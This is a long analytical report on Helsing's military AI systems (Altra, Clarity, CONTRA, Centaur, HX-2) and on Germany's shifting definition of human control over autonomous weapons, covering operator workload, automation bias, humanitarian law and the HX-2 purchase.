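In September 2025 Helsing agreed to connect Altra to SitaWare, command software from the Danish company Systematic. In their joint press release (ASDNews, 2025), the companies promise "quicker decisions" and "precision mass strike capabilities". *DSEI 2025* (Rozouvan, 2025) describes how Altra would draw up a plan for a swarm of drones and soldiers would launch them. Software on board would analyse the sensor data during the flight, and SitaWare would pass the results up the chain of command.

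Gundbert Scherf said the main aim was "less operators and more drones". That makes sense for Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, and for European armies that might be outnumbered. It also gives each remaining operator more to check.

Maxwell Adams, a Helsing product director, said missions with the new system could be "10 times faster" than those in which one operator flies one drone and reviews its pictures afterwards. Much of the gain could therefore come from analysing the pictures during the flight, which needn't rush anyone's decision to attack. Helsing also calls Altra a "10x force multiplier", which Barone says is hard to verify from public information.

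Even so, faster software puts indirect pressure on the operator. If an operator spends 30 seconds of an hour-long mission checking the target, the check takes up less than 1% of the time. If everything else speeds up until the mission lasts six minutes, the same check takes up about 8%, and a commander who wants to save more time will start to notice it.

The number of drones puts more direct pressure on the operator. Suppose one person is directing ten HX-2s, and each drone requests confirmation of a target within the same minute. The operator has six seconds per target to find the right picture, compare the vehicle with the reconnaissance report, look for civilians and decide. Participants in both experiments had at least a second longer for each choice, and their choices were much simpler and put no lives at risk.

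The operator doesn't have to answer all ten within the minute, however, because an HX-2 can circle while it waits. If the operator takes 20 seconds over each target, the last drone waits three minutes for its turn, and at cruising speed it uses a little over four kilometres of its range. That is a small loss of range for more than three times as long to look at each target. But the enemy also has three more minutes to hide the tank, jam the link or shoot at the drone.

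So the six seconds are avoidable even with a swarm. Helsing could design Altra to hold drones in a queue and show each request only after the operator has dealt with the previous one. An army could also limit how many armed drones one person may direct at the moment of attack, while letting that person supervise more in transit. Helsing says its ground stations let an operator take control of a drone and designate a target, but it has not said how Altra handles several requests at once.

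An American research programme shows why it is important to separate these two jobs. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a team that designed software to let one person deploy and monitor up to 250 unmanned vehicles. The team brought 183 vehicles to its final exercise, 139 of them aircraft, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). One person may well be able to watch that many machines move around a town, but could not seriously consider 139 separate attacks in a few minutes.

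### Clarity and the decisions before the decision

Helsing presented Clarity on 11 November 2026 as a European alternative to Maven, the American company Palantir's targeting software. Clarity starts work earlier than Altra, which mainly directs a battle already under way, and begins with the search for targets. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, search sensor data, written reports and public sources for enemy forces and positions. Clarity then provides information about suitable weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Helsing Unveils AI Military Software To Challenge Palantir* (2026).

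Helsing has described the human role in more detail for Clarity than for any of its other targeting products. *Helsing Clarity aims to 'connect what is seen to what is struck'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Clarity nominates a target only if independent sources agree, confidence is high and an operator confirms. The operator reviews the evidence, selects each target to engage and authorises every hand-off to a weapon. Clarity records each decision with the name of the person who made it. If Clarity works as described, a human is in the loop at several points.

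The operator can only decide on what reaches the screen, though. Suppose Clarity nominates a building as an enemy command post. Before the operator sees it, other people and the software have already made several choices:

- An army has decided which sensors and reports Clarity can search.
- Someone has set the level of confidence that a nomination needs.
- The agents have judged that two sources agree and that neither depends on the other.
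- They have selected the evidence to show and left out the rest.
- The software has matched the building with a weapon, which affects how large the explosion will be.

The independence of the sources is especially important. If two sources are each wrong about one building in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same building only once in a hundred cases. If one is a written report based on the other's drone video, the error rate is still one in ten. The operator would see two sources in both cases, and Helsing has not explained how its agents distinguish these cases.

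The operator may also receive the evidence as a summary written by AI. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post from a British AI security programme, warns that such explanations can hide faulty reasoning. To check a convincing paragraph about radio traffic near the building, the operator would need to open the original recordings, which takes time and may require knowing a language the operator doesn't speak.

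The Israeli army used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said operators had only seconds to judge its suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept may have mattered more than the operators' final decision. That threshold affects how many wrong names reach an operator, whichever account is right.

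Clarity could still improve human control. A tired analyst with 400 unread reports may miss the one showing that a school has moved into the building, and an agent might find it. Software can also apply the same standard at any hour. Because buildings and dug-in positions rarely move, an operator can often spend an hour reviewing a target if the army allows it.

Armies will be tempted to use the time for more targets instead. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which an American corps using Maven with 20 people performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Not all of those 2,000 people checked evidence, but any who did could have noticed a mistake. With far fewer people involved, catching errors depends more on each remaining operator.

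Linnemann (2026) writes in *Clarity* that the burden on the person who confirms grows as the AI in Helsing's system proposes more. He finds the log of names interesting but asks how much responsibility would then stay with the operator. An investigator could learn from the log who approved the strike on the building. The log would be far more useful if it also recorded what that person saw, how long they looked and which evidence Clarity had left out. Without those details, an army could blame an operator for an error that nobody in that position could have caught.

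Helsing did not say at the launch whether any army uses Clarity. Stenlund (2026), in *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem*, reports that it has been tested in Ukraine, and The Munich Eye's *Helsing unveils AI platform for military real-time analysis* cites reports that the German army is testing it. No results from either country have been published, so outsiders cannot tell how often operators reject a nomination. If operators approved 998 out of 1,000 nominations, it could be because Clarity was excellent or because they weren't really checking its nominations.

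### CONTRA and the case for faster machines

CONTRA, which Helsing presented on 26 October 2026, gives the machine more authority. It combines data from radar, cameras and microphones into one picture of the sky and can direct many kinds of weapon against drones and missiles. Safronov (2026) writes in *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* that CONTRA decides on interceptions autonomously "while maintaining human oversight". That sounds like a human on the loop, although Helsing has not said so explicitly.

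The short time available is a good reason to accept less human control here. Suppose a jet-powered drone is flying towards a power station at 600 km/h, or 10 kilometres a minute. CONTRA detects it 20 kilometres away and has to destroy it at least 5 kilometres from the station, so the interception must happen within 90 seconds. Helsing's AD-1 interceptor flies at just over 700 km/h and needs about 25 seconds to cover those 5 kilometres. That leaves roughly a minute to identify the drone and launch.

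A trained person can make one such decision in a minute, but if 30 drones arrive together, one operator has about two seconds for each. An HX-2 crew that runs out of time can leave its drone circling, whereas an air defence crew that waits in effect lets the attacker through.

Helsing designed CONTRA for large attacks. Linnemann (2026), in *CONTRA*, writes that Russia uses around 4,000 of the fast Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month. Helsing says CONTRA can deal with hundreds or thousands of targets at once. Even a large staff could not approve that many one by one.

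Interception also usually endangers fewer people than a ground strike, which can kill the people in a school bus if it goes wrong. The targets are drones and missiles that have nobody on board and are already attacking, and no bystanders are near them in the sky, so an error often just wastes an interceptor. The people most at risk are generally those under attack, and they benefit from a fast decision.

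The important exceptions are aircraft with people in them and debris that falls on a town. In two cases, having a person approve the shot did not prevent disaster. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion, because the ship's computer had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and its crew accepted its answer and fired, killing both airmen.

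These exceptions matter more for a system in Germany or Poland than for one in Ukraine, which closed its airspace to civilian flights when Russia invaded. Helsing has shown CONTRA's launchers in a line along a border. In peacetime, airliners would cross that border every few minutes, so rules that work well near Kyiv might be reckless there. CONTRA would need strict limits on the speed, height and direction of anything it may attack without approval, and probably a human in the loop for everything else.

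Airbus has been more open about this choice. Its interceptor drone Bird of Prey prompts the operator for permission to attack. According to Airbus (2026), it attacks once the operator agrees or, "depending on the chosen setup", if the operator does not intervene. A buyer can therefore have a human in the loop or on the loop. CONTRA may offer a similar choice, but there is no public description of its settings.

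Safronov reports that the AD-1 launches immediately when the system detects a target. A person might still identify the target and decide whether to attack, because the interceptor can wait in the air and takes guidance from the ground on its way. But Helsing built CONTRA to keep working when communications fail, and an operator who has lost the connection can't stop the attack. As with the HX-2, the company would need to explain what happens then.

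CONTRA can also control the HX-2. Scherf said that Helsing's strike drones should become part of a system like CONTRA, but he did not say what kind of target they would attack. If the HX-2 attacks only other drones, the case for letting a machine decide still applies. If CONTRA can send it to destroy a launcher on the ground, there may be a crew, a farmhouse or a road beside the target, and most of the case based on speed and low risk no longer holds. Helsing would then have to keep the HX-2's confirmation step, even though the rest of the system works without one.

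### Centaur and the CA-1 Europa

Helsing trains Centaur, its AI pilot, partly by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, according to the company's announcement of the project. Because Centaur develops its tactics through practice rather than following a written list, a person supervising it may not know what it will do next.

In the early summer of 2025, Helsing and Saab let Centaur fly a real Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. It practised fighting beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and long-range missiles, against a Gripen D flown by a human. *Helsing (company)* reports that the result did not show which of the two was better, although Helsing says Centaur does better than people in simulated dogfights.

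A pilot sat in the Gripen E throughout as a safeguard. Ukrinform reported that the pilot did not intervene after switching Centaur on, and that the AI made all the decisions about manoeuvres and engaging the target. Saab, however, said in its announcement of the trials that Centaur cued the pilot to fire. In Saab's version, the AI flew the aircraft into position and chose the moment, but the pilot decided whether to fire.

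The trials did not involve firing live missiles at the other pilot, so they could not show how either arrangement would work in combat. They do show that Centaur can bring an aircraft to the point of attack. A pilot who gets the signal to fire has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether to agree, using a picture of the situation that comes largely from the same sensors and software. Refusing might also expose the pilot to an enemy missile, which gives them a strong reason to trust the machine.

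The CA-1 Europa will have no pilot on board. Helsing plans it as an 11-metre jet that weighs about four tonnes, flies at just under the speed of sound and operates alone or in a swarm. Jennings, in *Helsing reveals CA-1 Europa autonomous UCAV*, reports that Centaur can fly it and that it has an internal weapons bay for strikes deep in enemy territory. Operators will plan, control and monitor its missions through a command system.

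Helsing (2025) promises in its fact sheet that the aircraft will be capable of "fully autonomous operations in contested and denied environments". A denied environment is one where the enemy prevents aircraft from operating normally, usually by jamming communications and navigation and using air defences. The fact sheet does not specify who approves the release of a weapon in these environments, or whether anyone has to.

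Helsing had made a clearer promise the year before, when it agreed to work with Airbus on an unmanned aircraft to accompany fighter jets. In Airbus's press release (2024), Scherf said that "whilst we will always have a human in the loop", the most dangerous parts of an unmanned mission would need a high degree of autonomy. Airbus's defence chief, Mike Schoellhorn, said the fighter pilots would always have the authority to decide, but he also listed "target reconnaissance and destruction" among the tasks the unmanned aircraft would take over.

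Both promises can hold if the pilot chooses the target and the aircraft does the rest. Before the aircraft loses contact, a pilot could order it to destroy a particular bridge. This is harder with a mobile air defence launcher, which may have moved by the time the aircraft arrives. The aircraft must then search for the launcher, which is the most dangerous part of the mission and happens where a person is least likely to have a working link. Without a link, either the aircraft leaves without attacking or Scherf's "always" no longer holds.

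The Royal Australian Air Force describes a version of the CA-1 for electronic warfare, which disrupts enemy sensors and air defences. Jamming a radar by mistake can cause harm, but it is far less final than destroying one. A customer could therefore reasonably let Centaur jam radars on its own while keeping people in charge of weapons. The aircraft's first flight is planned for 2027, so Helsing still has time to write down such a rule.

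### Operator training and screen design

Helsing's most practical answer to automation bias is to train the people who use its systems. Its HX-2 simulator, shown at the Nuremberg trade fair in February 2026, is linked to Altra and can simulate bad weather, heavy jamming and several kinds of target. Barone reports that the company wants the simulator to teach people to decide under pressure, understand the system's limitations and keep control over attacks. Instructors can review each exercise with the trainee afterwards.

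A simulator can produce errors on demand. An instructor could label a tractor as a tank in one case out of 20 and count how often trainees notice, then repeat the test with five drones and with ten, after an hour and after a night without sleep. These tests would measure most of the factors in Helsing's ethics text and give an army an evidence-based limit on the number of drones per operator. Helsing has not said whether it runs such tests.

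The company also wants the simulator to shorten initial training. New soldiers can quickly learn to fly a drone that mostly flies itself, and Ukraine needs them soon. But learning when to distrust a machine probably takes longer, because trainees need to see it fail in different ways. The West Point cadets had far more preparation than a short operator course could provide.

Better screens could help even a busy operator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies such as making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, asking them for a reason whether they agree or disagree, and checking a sample of their approvals. An HX-2 operator could look at the drone's picture for three seconds before the label "tank" appears. That delay would matter little with one drone, but with ten requests in a minute it would take up half of that minute.

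The closest thing to a description of how Helsing designs its screens is *Autonomy and trust*, on the personal website etienne-co.pages.dev. The site's undated posts are by someone who says they design interfaces at Helsing. The posts are not company statements, and nothing on the site confirms that any product uses the ideas. The designer wants rejecting a recommendation to be as easy as accepting it, and wants the screen to give more weight to the raw data when the AI is unsure.

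These ideas are sensible, but another of the designer's suggestions, to show operators how often the AI has been right in similar situations, could backfire. A note that the system was correct in 94% of such cases gives an operator useful information, but it may also lead a tired one to stop checking. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when people worked with consistently accurate software than when its accuracy varied. Only tests with operators could show which effect is stronger.

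### Whether ethics has stopped or changed a product

A company with ethics at its core should sometimes decide not to build a system, as well as making systems safer to use through training and better screens. Helsing is not publicly known to have declined or delayed a product on ethical grounds, and its ethics text doesn't mention such a case.

Helsing left the autonomous strike mode out of Ukraine's HX-2s, the only known case of it restricting a feature. This was a real concession, because it presumably made the drone less attractive to an army facing heavy jamming. But the restriction applied only to that version of the HX-2, and Simon Brünjes vouched for it only "at this time".

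Torsten Reil gave the question of whether to develop software for strike drones as an example of a difficult decision. Helsing developed the software and later built a strike drone as well. The discussion may have affected the design, for example by leading to the confirmation step, but the company has not said so.

The lack of other examples is only weak evidence that there are none. Companies seldom announce products they decided against, and a customer may insist on secrecy about a request that Helsing turned down. Some refusals also happen too early to be announced, such as when an engineer suggests a feature and a colleague talks them out of it.

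But Helsing would have a good reason to publish an example if it had one. It could better answer job candidates who ask about ethics by describing one abandoned project, without naming the customer, than by describing its workshops.

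## Germany's changing definition of human control and its purchase of the HX-2

Helsing's ethics text does not require a person to approve each attack, but a customer's rules could. Germany is buying the HX-2 for its army, so the government's definition of human control will affect how German soldiers use the drone. That definition has loosened since 2020, and the government has not said publicly whether an HX-2 may attack a tank that nobody has confirmed.

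### From the 2020 answer to the AI concept

In 2020 the Left Party's members of parliament sent the government written questions. The government replied in Drucksache 19/19638 that a human being must decide on the use of a weapon, control it and answer for it. In particular, a person had to make the decision to use lethal force and bear responsibility for it. Eckert quotes the reply in Correctiv's September 2026 investigation and contrasts it with a newer document from the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces.

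The newer document, BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is the defence ministry's concept for using AI in everything from office work to weapons. It took effect on 9 April 2026. In August the ministry released a public version, which follows a classified version in most respects.

Parts of the concept resemble the 2020 reply, such as the principle that people should keep control of critical decisions and AI should support those decisions instead of making them. But in the same chapter the ministry writes that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". It explains that people take part in selecting and attacking targets "whenever possible", but that not every use of a weapon requires them to. Combat in the air or at sea, far from civilians, may require less interaction than combat in a city.

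The distinction is reasonable in itself. Interaction means doing something at a particular moment, such as pressing a button to confirm a tank as a target. A person can also control a weapon through earlier choices about where, when and against what it may act. Anja Dahlmann, an arms control researcher, similarly told parliament before the concept existed that human control means understanding the situation and being able to intervene when the weapon selects and attacks targets, and that this need not involve handling the weapon directly.

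The ministry leaves out half of her definition. It lists nine things that people must do or be able to do for control, including training, testing, setting the rules of engagement and taking responsibility. The list does not include the ability to stop an attack. It is open-ended, so the ministry may still want that ability in some weapons, but a drone without it could meet every listed condition.

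Still, the change since 2020 is smaller than it appears. The 2020 reply was about the use of a weapon "as such", which a commander arguably decides by ordering a launch. The Bundeswehr also already had weapons that can select and attack targets automatically, such as the Patriot air defence system and the defences of its frigates, so the government can hardly have meant that a person approves every shot. The new concept states openly what the old reply left vague, and applies it to weapons in general instead of a few defensive ones.

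The contrast is sharper with an earlier government's statement about loitering weapons. A Bundestag paper quotes the statement, from the 2005–2009 parliament, as saying that the operator could watch the target until shortly before impact, correct the aim and "if necessary break off the attack". The statement described one weapon and did not set a general rule. But it said the operator could call off an attack at a late stage, and nobody has publicly shown that the HX-2 allows this.

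In the concept, the ministry wants a clear record of the "person or system component" responsible for every decision, which also fits badly with the 2020 reply. This may just be loose wording in a text that also covers office software, and the ministry writes elsewhere that people bear responsibility for violations of the law of war. It should still correct the phrase, because a system component cannot be prosecuted.

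### What the government rejects

The German government says it still opposes fully autonomous weapons. Its reply to parliament of 1 April 2026, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie*, divides weapons into those with automated functions, those with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government wants an international ban on the last group and rules for weapons with autonomous functions.

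Dividing weapons into permitted and prohibited groups according to human control helps only if "human control" has a fixed meaning. An HX-2 that attacked a tank no person had confirmed as a target would be permitted if choosing the search area counts as control, and prohibited otherwise.

The ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system narrows the proposed ban much further, so Germany can sincerely reject "killer robots" while giving up very little. The weapon must be designed primarily to use lethal force against people alone, and it must perceive, assess, decide, act and learn without any human influence. A drone that hunts tanks does not meet the first condition because its target is a vehicle, even though the vehicle normally has several people inside. Almost no weapon would meet the second condition, since someone at least has to launch it.

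The same reply gives little detail on other points. Members of parliament from the AfD, a far-right party, asked who would be responsible if a software error led an autonomous weapon to attack civilians. The government answered that it could judge this only in a specific case. The AfD members also asked whether large drone swarms might make meaningful human control impossible or defences against them less effective. The government said it saw no such danger, because the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law.

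### The ship and the isolated soldiers

Correctiv asked the defence ministry what the new wording means in practice. A spokeswoman said that the decision to use military force "remains with humans", but that the role of partly autonomous functions depends on the case. The ministry gave two examples.

In the first example, a person activates a ship's defences, which then fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. This is close to what frigates can already do, and the need to react quickly is a good reason for it. Attack boats are the hard case because boats, unlike missiles, usually have people on board, and a fishing boat that approaches a warship too fast could look like an attacker. A crew that had activated its defences against missiles might not want them to fire at boats as well.

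The second example is suppressive fire at enemy positions to rescue soldiers who have been cut off. Suppressive fire is meant to keep the enemy under cover so that they can't shoot or move. The ministry says it could continue "without further human interaction". The word "further" implies that somebody has already picked the positions. Artillery crews already shell an area without approving each round.

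But this fire is aimed at people on land, and the soldiers awaiting rescue are nearby. They might move towards the position under fire, or the enemy soldiers in it might surrender. In either case, a person would have to notice and order the weapon to stop. The ministry did not say whether anyone in its example is watching and able to do that.

The ministry also declined to specify which decisions in the kill chain a person must make. The spokeswoman wrote that it could not make a general statement about the "concrete meaning of human control". A single rule would work poorly for both frigates and infantry drones, but the ministry could answer separately for each type of weapon, and it is about to issue the HX-2 to soldiers.

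### What humanitarian law requires

*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a 23-page opinion by the Bundestag's research service, concludes that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, does not prohibit a weapon just because it is autonomous. Nicole Gohlke, a Left Party member of parliament, requested the opinion, which the service finished on 6 November. It represents its authors' views and does not bind the government or a court.

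The opinion applies three long-standing duties to autonomous weapons:

- **Distinction:** soldiers must tell combatants from civilians, and military from civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** the harm they expect to cause civilians must not be excessive for the military advantage they expect to gain.
- **Precaution:** they must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, before and during the attack.

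These duties fall on people, such as the commander who sends a drone, rather than on the drone's software. The government told parliament that armed unmanned systems must meet the same legal requirements as other weapons, according to the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026).

The opinion became public on 24 November, while German soldiers were testing strike drones in Lithuania, and journalists drew opposite conclusions from it. Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, reported that the experts considered it currently unlawful for weapons to identify and select targets without human intervention, because deciding whether a person or object is a legitimate target takes "a contextual understanding" that algorithms lack. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, answered the same day that the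 opinion is about autonomous weapons in general and that the Bundeswehr's drones look comparatively unproblematic under it.

Wiegold, a defence journalist, quotes the conclusion at length, and it is more permissive than Monroy's summary. According to the quoted text, the result of an attack must comply with the law, whether a person or a machine decided on it. How much human intervention this requires depends mainly on the state of the technology and the abilities of the particular weapon. The law does not specify which decisions must involve a person, or to what extent.

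Both accounts can be correct, because one is about today's machines and the other is about the law. If software can't yet judge whether a farmhouse beside a tank makes an attack disproportionate, a person has to. If software could judge this reliably in future, this reasoning would no longer require a person to do it. The requirement for human intervention therefore depends on the limits of current technology, and it could end without any change in the law.

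"Human intervention" can also mean choosing one particular tank before launch, without confirming the strike just before impact. Monroy's headline, in which the experts call autonomous functions "incompatible", therefore goes too far. He also attributes to the opinion the remark that combat in the air and at sea may need less interaction than combat in cities. But the ministry's concept contains nearly the same sentence, and one section of the opinion covers the ministry's guidelines, so the experts were probably describing the government's view.

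Wiegold, on the other hand, wrote in his headline that kamikaze drones are not the problem. The opinion doesn't establish this either, because the experts did not examine how the HX-2 or any other drone works.

### The conditions for a drone without a link

The most useful part of the opinion for judging the HX-2 covers weapons that have lost their data link. In the passage that Wiegold quotes, the experts write that losing the ability to intervene does not by itself end human control. They then set out conditions that others have proposed:

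1. The weapon attacks only a specific target that people identified beforehand, and does not work from a general target profile.
2. The area and time in which it acts alone are extremely small.
3. When the time runs out or it leaves the area, it switches itself off or returns to base.
4. Its behaviour stays predictable if a sensor fails or conditions change unexpectedly.

A drone that finishes an attack on a confirmed tank could easily meet these conditions. The target is known, the flight lasts seconds or a few minutes, and the drone destroys itself at the end.

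The passage ends with a looser test, under which use without continuous supervision is conceivable if the attack options are limited in time and space, if people can predict with sufficient certainty what will happen in the area, and if they can establish beforehand that the attack will probably be lawful. This test doesn't mention a specific target, so a drone searching for one could meet it without meeting the strict conditions.

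### A drone told to find a tank

Suppose a German crew sends a strike drone to destroy any tank it finds in a square of countryside two kilometres on each side. Jamming cuts the link before the drone finds a tank, and it keeps searching on its own.

The strict conditions would prohibit this attack outright, because "any tank" is a general target profile. Under the looser test, whether the attack is allowed depends on what the crew knows about the square.

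To respect distinction, the drone's crew needs to know that any tank in the square belongs to the enemy and is still a military target. If its own side has no tanks nearby, the crew can know before launch whose tank it is, but not whether the people inside will be trying to surrender when the drone arrives.

Proportionality depends even more on the moment of the attack. A tank in an empty field may be a lawful target, but may no longer be one minutes later if a crowded bus pulls up beside it. Since the drone can't weigh the harm to the passengers against the military value of destroying the tank, the crew must have good reason to expect that no bus will come. They could have such a reason in a closed military training area, but rarely in a village.

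Precaution normally includes calling off an attack when it becomes clear that something is wrong. Nobody can do this without a link to the drone, so the crew has to compensate partly by setting a short time limit. If civilian vehicles enter the square at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 4% within five minutes and 39% within an hour. A crew that gives the drone an hour therefore takes a much greater risk with civilians' lives than one that gives the same drone, running the same software, five minutes.

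The opinion's reasoning would probably allow the attack for a few minutes in a small, well-watched, empty area, and rule it out almost anywhere people live. The strict conditions would not allow it even in the empty area.

The government has not answered this case, but its likely answer follows from the concept. In its list, the ministry asks people to set "a precise framework" for a weapon's mission, covering the goal, target types, duration and area. The crew has done this by telling the drone to destroy tanks within a set square for a set time. If the crew is trained, the drone has passed its tests and legal review, and a commander takes responsibility, the government could say that the attack was under human control even though nobody saw the tank.

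The ministry would probably add that a person must confirm the tank "whenever possible". That restricts attacks while the link works. Once the link breaks, confirmation is impossible, so the rule no longer requires it when it would matter most. The government could still forbid such attacks near a town, because the concept expects more interaction there. But it has not published how much more, or what should happen when a drone over a town loses its link.

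### Sauer's case for a national rule

Researchers had asked for a clear German rule for years before the concept appeared. Dahlmann (2023) told parliament that national guidance consisted essentially of two sentences in the coalition agreement, whereas the United States had had a directive since 2012. Metis' *Unbemannte Systeme* (2022), a study from the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, called for the armed forces to buy more drones, including loitering munitions, and to adopt an official doctrine on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets.

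Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the same university, made the fullest case in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, written around 2022. He expected that nearly every weapon would eventually be able to perform the critical functions by itself "at the push of a button". He argued that sorting weapons into autonomous and non-autonomous ones would then be pointless, and that a rule should settle what the person does and what the machine does, and when and where. The HX-2 fits his prediction well, since a small software change could probably remove its confirmation step.

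He proposed that Germany bind itself to keep effective human control over all Bundeswehr weapons. Germany would give up weapons for which it can't guarantee such control, and any that target people by features such as their face, gait or body heat. The armed forces would then turn this commitment into detailed procedures for each situation. A frigate on the open sea could defend itself automatically against missiles. But when infantry use a loitering munition in a built-up area, a person would have to select the target and decide on the attack, for ethical and legal reasons.

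Sauer gave several reasons not to leave decisions to kill to machines. If an algorithm kills civilians unlawfully, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. Delegating the killing of soldiers to software treats them as objects, even where the law allows soldiers to kill them. And opposing systems that react to each other at machine speed could start a "flash war", much as trading algorithms can crash a market within minutes.

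The usual objection is that Russia won't follow such rules. Sauer replied that Germany would lose nothing of military value by following them, because the Bundeswehr doesn't want weapons that hunt people and could still use other weapons under human control. Caution also protects soldiers themselves, because an enemy can easily fool image recognition, and the drone may then attack its own side.

Sauer's examples of such failures, including software that mistook turtles for rifles, are several years old, and recognition has improved a lot since. His point still applies when an enemy is trying to deceive the drone. But he underestimates how often, under heavy jamming, his rule would make drones return without attacking because they couldn't get confirmation. A better argument for the rule is that these missed attacks are worth accepting near civilians, where the rule is also strictest.

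The 2026 concept includes part of what he wanted. It is a public text that makes control depend on the context and keeps commanders responsible. It does not include his rule for loitering munitions in built-up areas, which is the part that would restrict the HX-2. If the Bundeswehr has such a rule in its procedures, it has not published them.

According to Wiegold, who discloses that he and Sauer make a podcast together, Sauer said in November 2026 that the loitering munitions raise no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. This is consistent with Sauer's earlier position if "correctly" means that a person has chosen the target, but not if the drone may choose one after losing its link.

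Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, also finds that human control needs a more precise definition, and he wants Germany to work hard for international regulation. Sauer would start with a national rule, since a government that has bound itself can argue more credibly for binding others. His order looks better after the latest UN talks, which did not produce a binding ban, because Germany can adopt a national rule without other countries' consent.

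### The purchase

Parliament's budget committee approved the purchase on 25 February 2026, six weeks before the AI concept took effect. Helsing and its Berlin competitor Stark each received a first order worth about €268 million, with options for more. The approval was a large step because German politicians had long been reluctant to arm drones. It came amid press reports of problems with the HX-2 in Ukraine.

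The options could be worth far more than the first orders. Gizmodo's *Spotify Founder’s Drone Startup Wins German Military Contracts*, citing the *Financial Times*, put the maximum at €1.46 billion for Helsing, more than five times its first order, and €2.86 billion for Stark.

Parliament attached conditions. According to osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones*, the companies first supply a fixed number of drones, which must pass qualification and meet the armed forces' requirements before the ministry can spend the full amount. (The €150 million in the headline seems to be a mistake. The committee votes on every defence contract above €25 million, and the article apparently multiplied that threshold by the six projects on the agenda.)

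In the live-fire tests that followed, Stark completed its part in late August, ahead of Helsing, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Höller reports that the procurement office expects deliveries and troop training to begin before the end of the year, although neither drone has finished its qualification.

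Later in November, Germany's armoured brigade in Lithuania tested around 100 of the two companies' drones in an exercise called Freedom Shield II. Monroy reports that the drones circled over the Rūdninkai training area, south of Vilnius and 20 kilometres from Belarus, and then dived at tanks. Their warheads held plaster instead of explosive. The army plans to equip this brigade first, from 2027.

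Reconnaissance drones from a third company, Quantum Systems, supplied the target data, so an operator who confirms a tank has a second view of it when everything works. But software reportedly also helped to find the tanks and assign them to the strike drones. Wiegold similarly writes that, "so far", a person oversees the process, while the software carries out much of it and the operator only confirms or approves the steps.

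An exercise on a closed range can show whether the crews and their equipment work together. A harder test of human control would place civilian vehicles, wrecks and friendly tanks among the targets. The Bundeswehr has not said whether it ran such a test.

### Whether the contract requires a person to confirm

There is no public evidence that the contract or its technical requirements oblige Helsing to include a confirmation step. Neither document is public, and the parliamentary conditions reported in the press are about quality and qualification. The Bundeswehr's statement that its loitering munitions attack after an operator's decision describes how soldiers are meant to use the drone. It doesn't show that the drone is unable to attack without that decision.

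Some contractual requirement for human control is still likely. The ministry tells the public that people decide, and it would be careless to buy thousands of drones without putting that in the contract. The government has also told parliament that it uses its contracts to influence how companies train their AI. But the wording would have to be stricter than the Bundeswehr's public statement, which a launch command could satisfy. A clear clause would forbid an attack unless the operator had confirmed that particular target, and state how long a confirmation stays valid.

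The AI concept should make such a clause easier to enforce. When an outside company makes design decisions, the ministry wants proof that the product follows NATO's principles for responsible AI, to avoid a gap in responsibility. This partly addresses the worry that Helsing decides how its weapons behave before any state has ordered them. Weapons with AI must also pass the legal review that the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires for new weapons.

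After the first delivery, someone who did not work on the system's development must validate it again whenever it is substantially changed or retrained. The validation covers how the system behaves when something goes wrong, which clearly includes losing the data link. If the ministry applies this strictly, Helsing could not remove the confirmation step in a routine update without anyone noticing. However, the concept does not say that the validator must come from outside the company, and it tells officials not to restrict or delay the use of AI substantially. Because the drone may need new software every couple of weeks, officials will be under constant pressure not to hold up updates.

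The ministry wants to avoid closed, proprietary software where it can, but Helsing encrypts the HX-2's software. When asked whether the Bundeswehr demands the source code from companies such as Helsing, the government said only that it makes "contractual provision" for key technologies. That could mean full access to the code, a copy held by a third party, or only a promise of support.

Most of the possible spending on the HX-2 is still to come, so parliament's budget committee could ask the ministry to confirm, in a classified session if necessary, that the drone does not attack an unconfirmed target when its radio link breaks. Gohlke has already called for a review of the drones. She told Monroy that anyone who buys drones able to attack without a radio link "knowingly accepts breaches of international law". Her claim is too sweeping, since finishing an attack on a confirmed tank can be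 lawful, but her call for a review is reasonable.

### Whether Helsing demands more than Germany

Germany's written standards are stricter than Helsing's on most points, mainly because Helsing has published so few. But Helsing's executives have promised more than the German government has about confirming each target.

| Question | Helsing's ethics text | Public statements by Helsing's people | The ministry's AI concept |
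|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person confirm each target? | No rule | Yes, today; Brünjes left open what would happen in a full-scale war | "Whenever possible", but not for every use |
| May a drone without a link choose a target? | No rule | Ukraine's version did not, as of July 2025 | Not ruled out, if people have set the target type, area and duration |
| Who checks the system? | Nobody named | Nobody named | Staff who did not develop it, plus a legal review |
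| Who answers for a wrong strike? | No rule | Politicians, commanders and soldiers, according to Tallis | The people who decide on the weapon's use |

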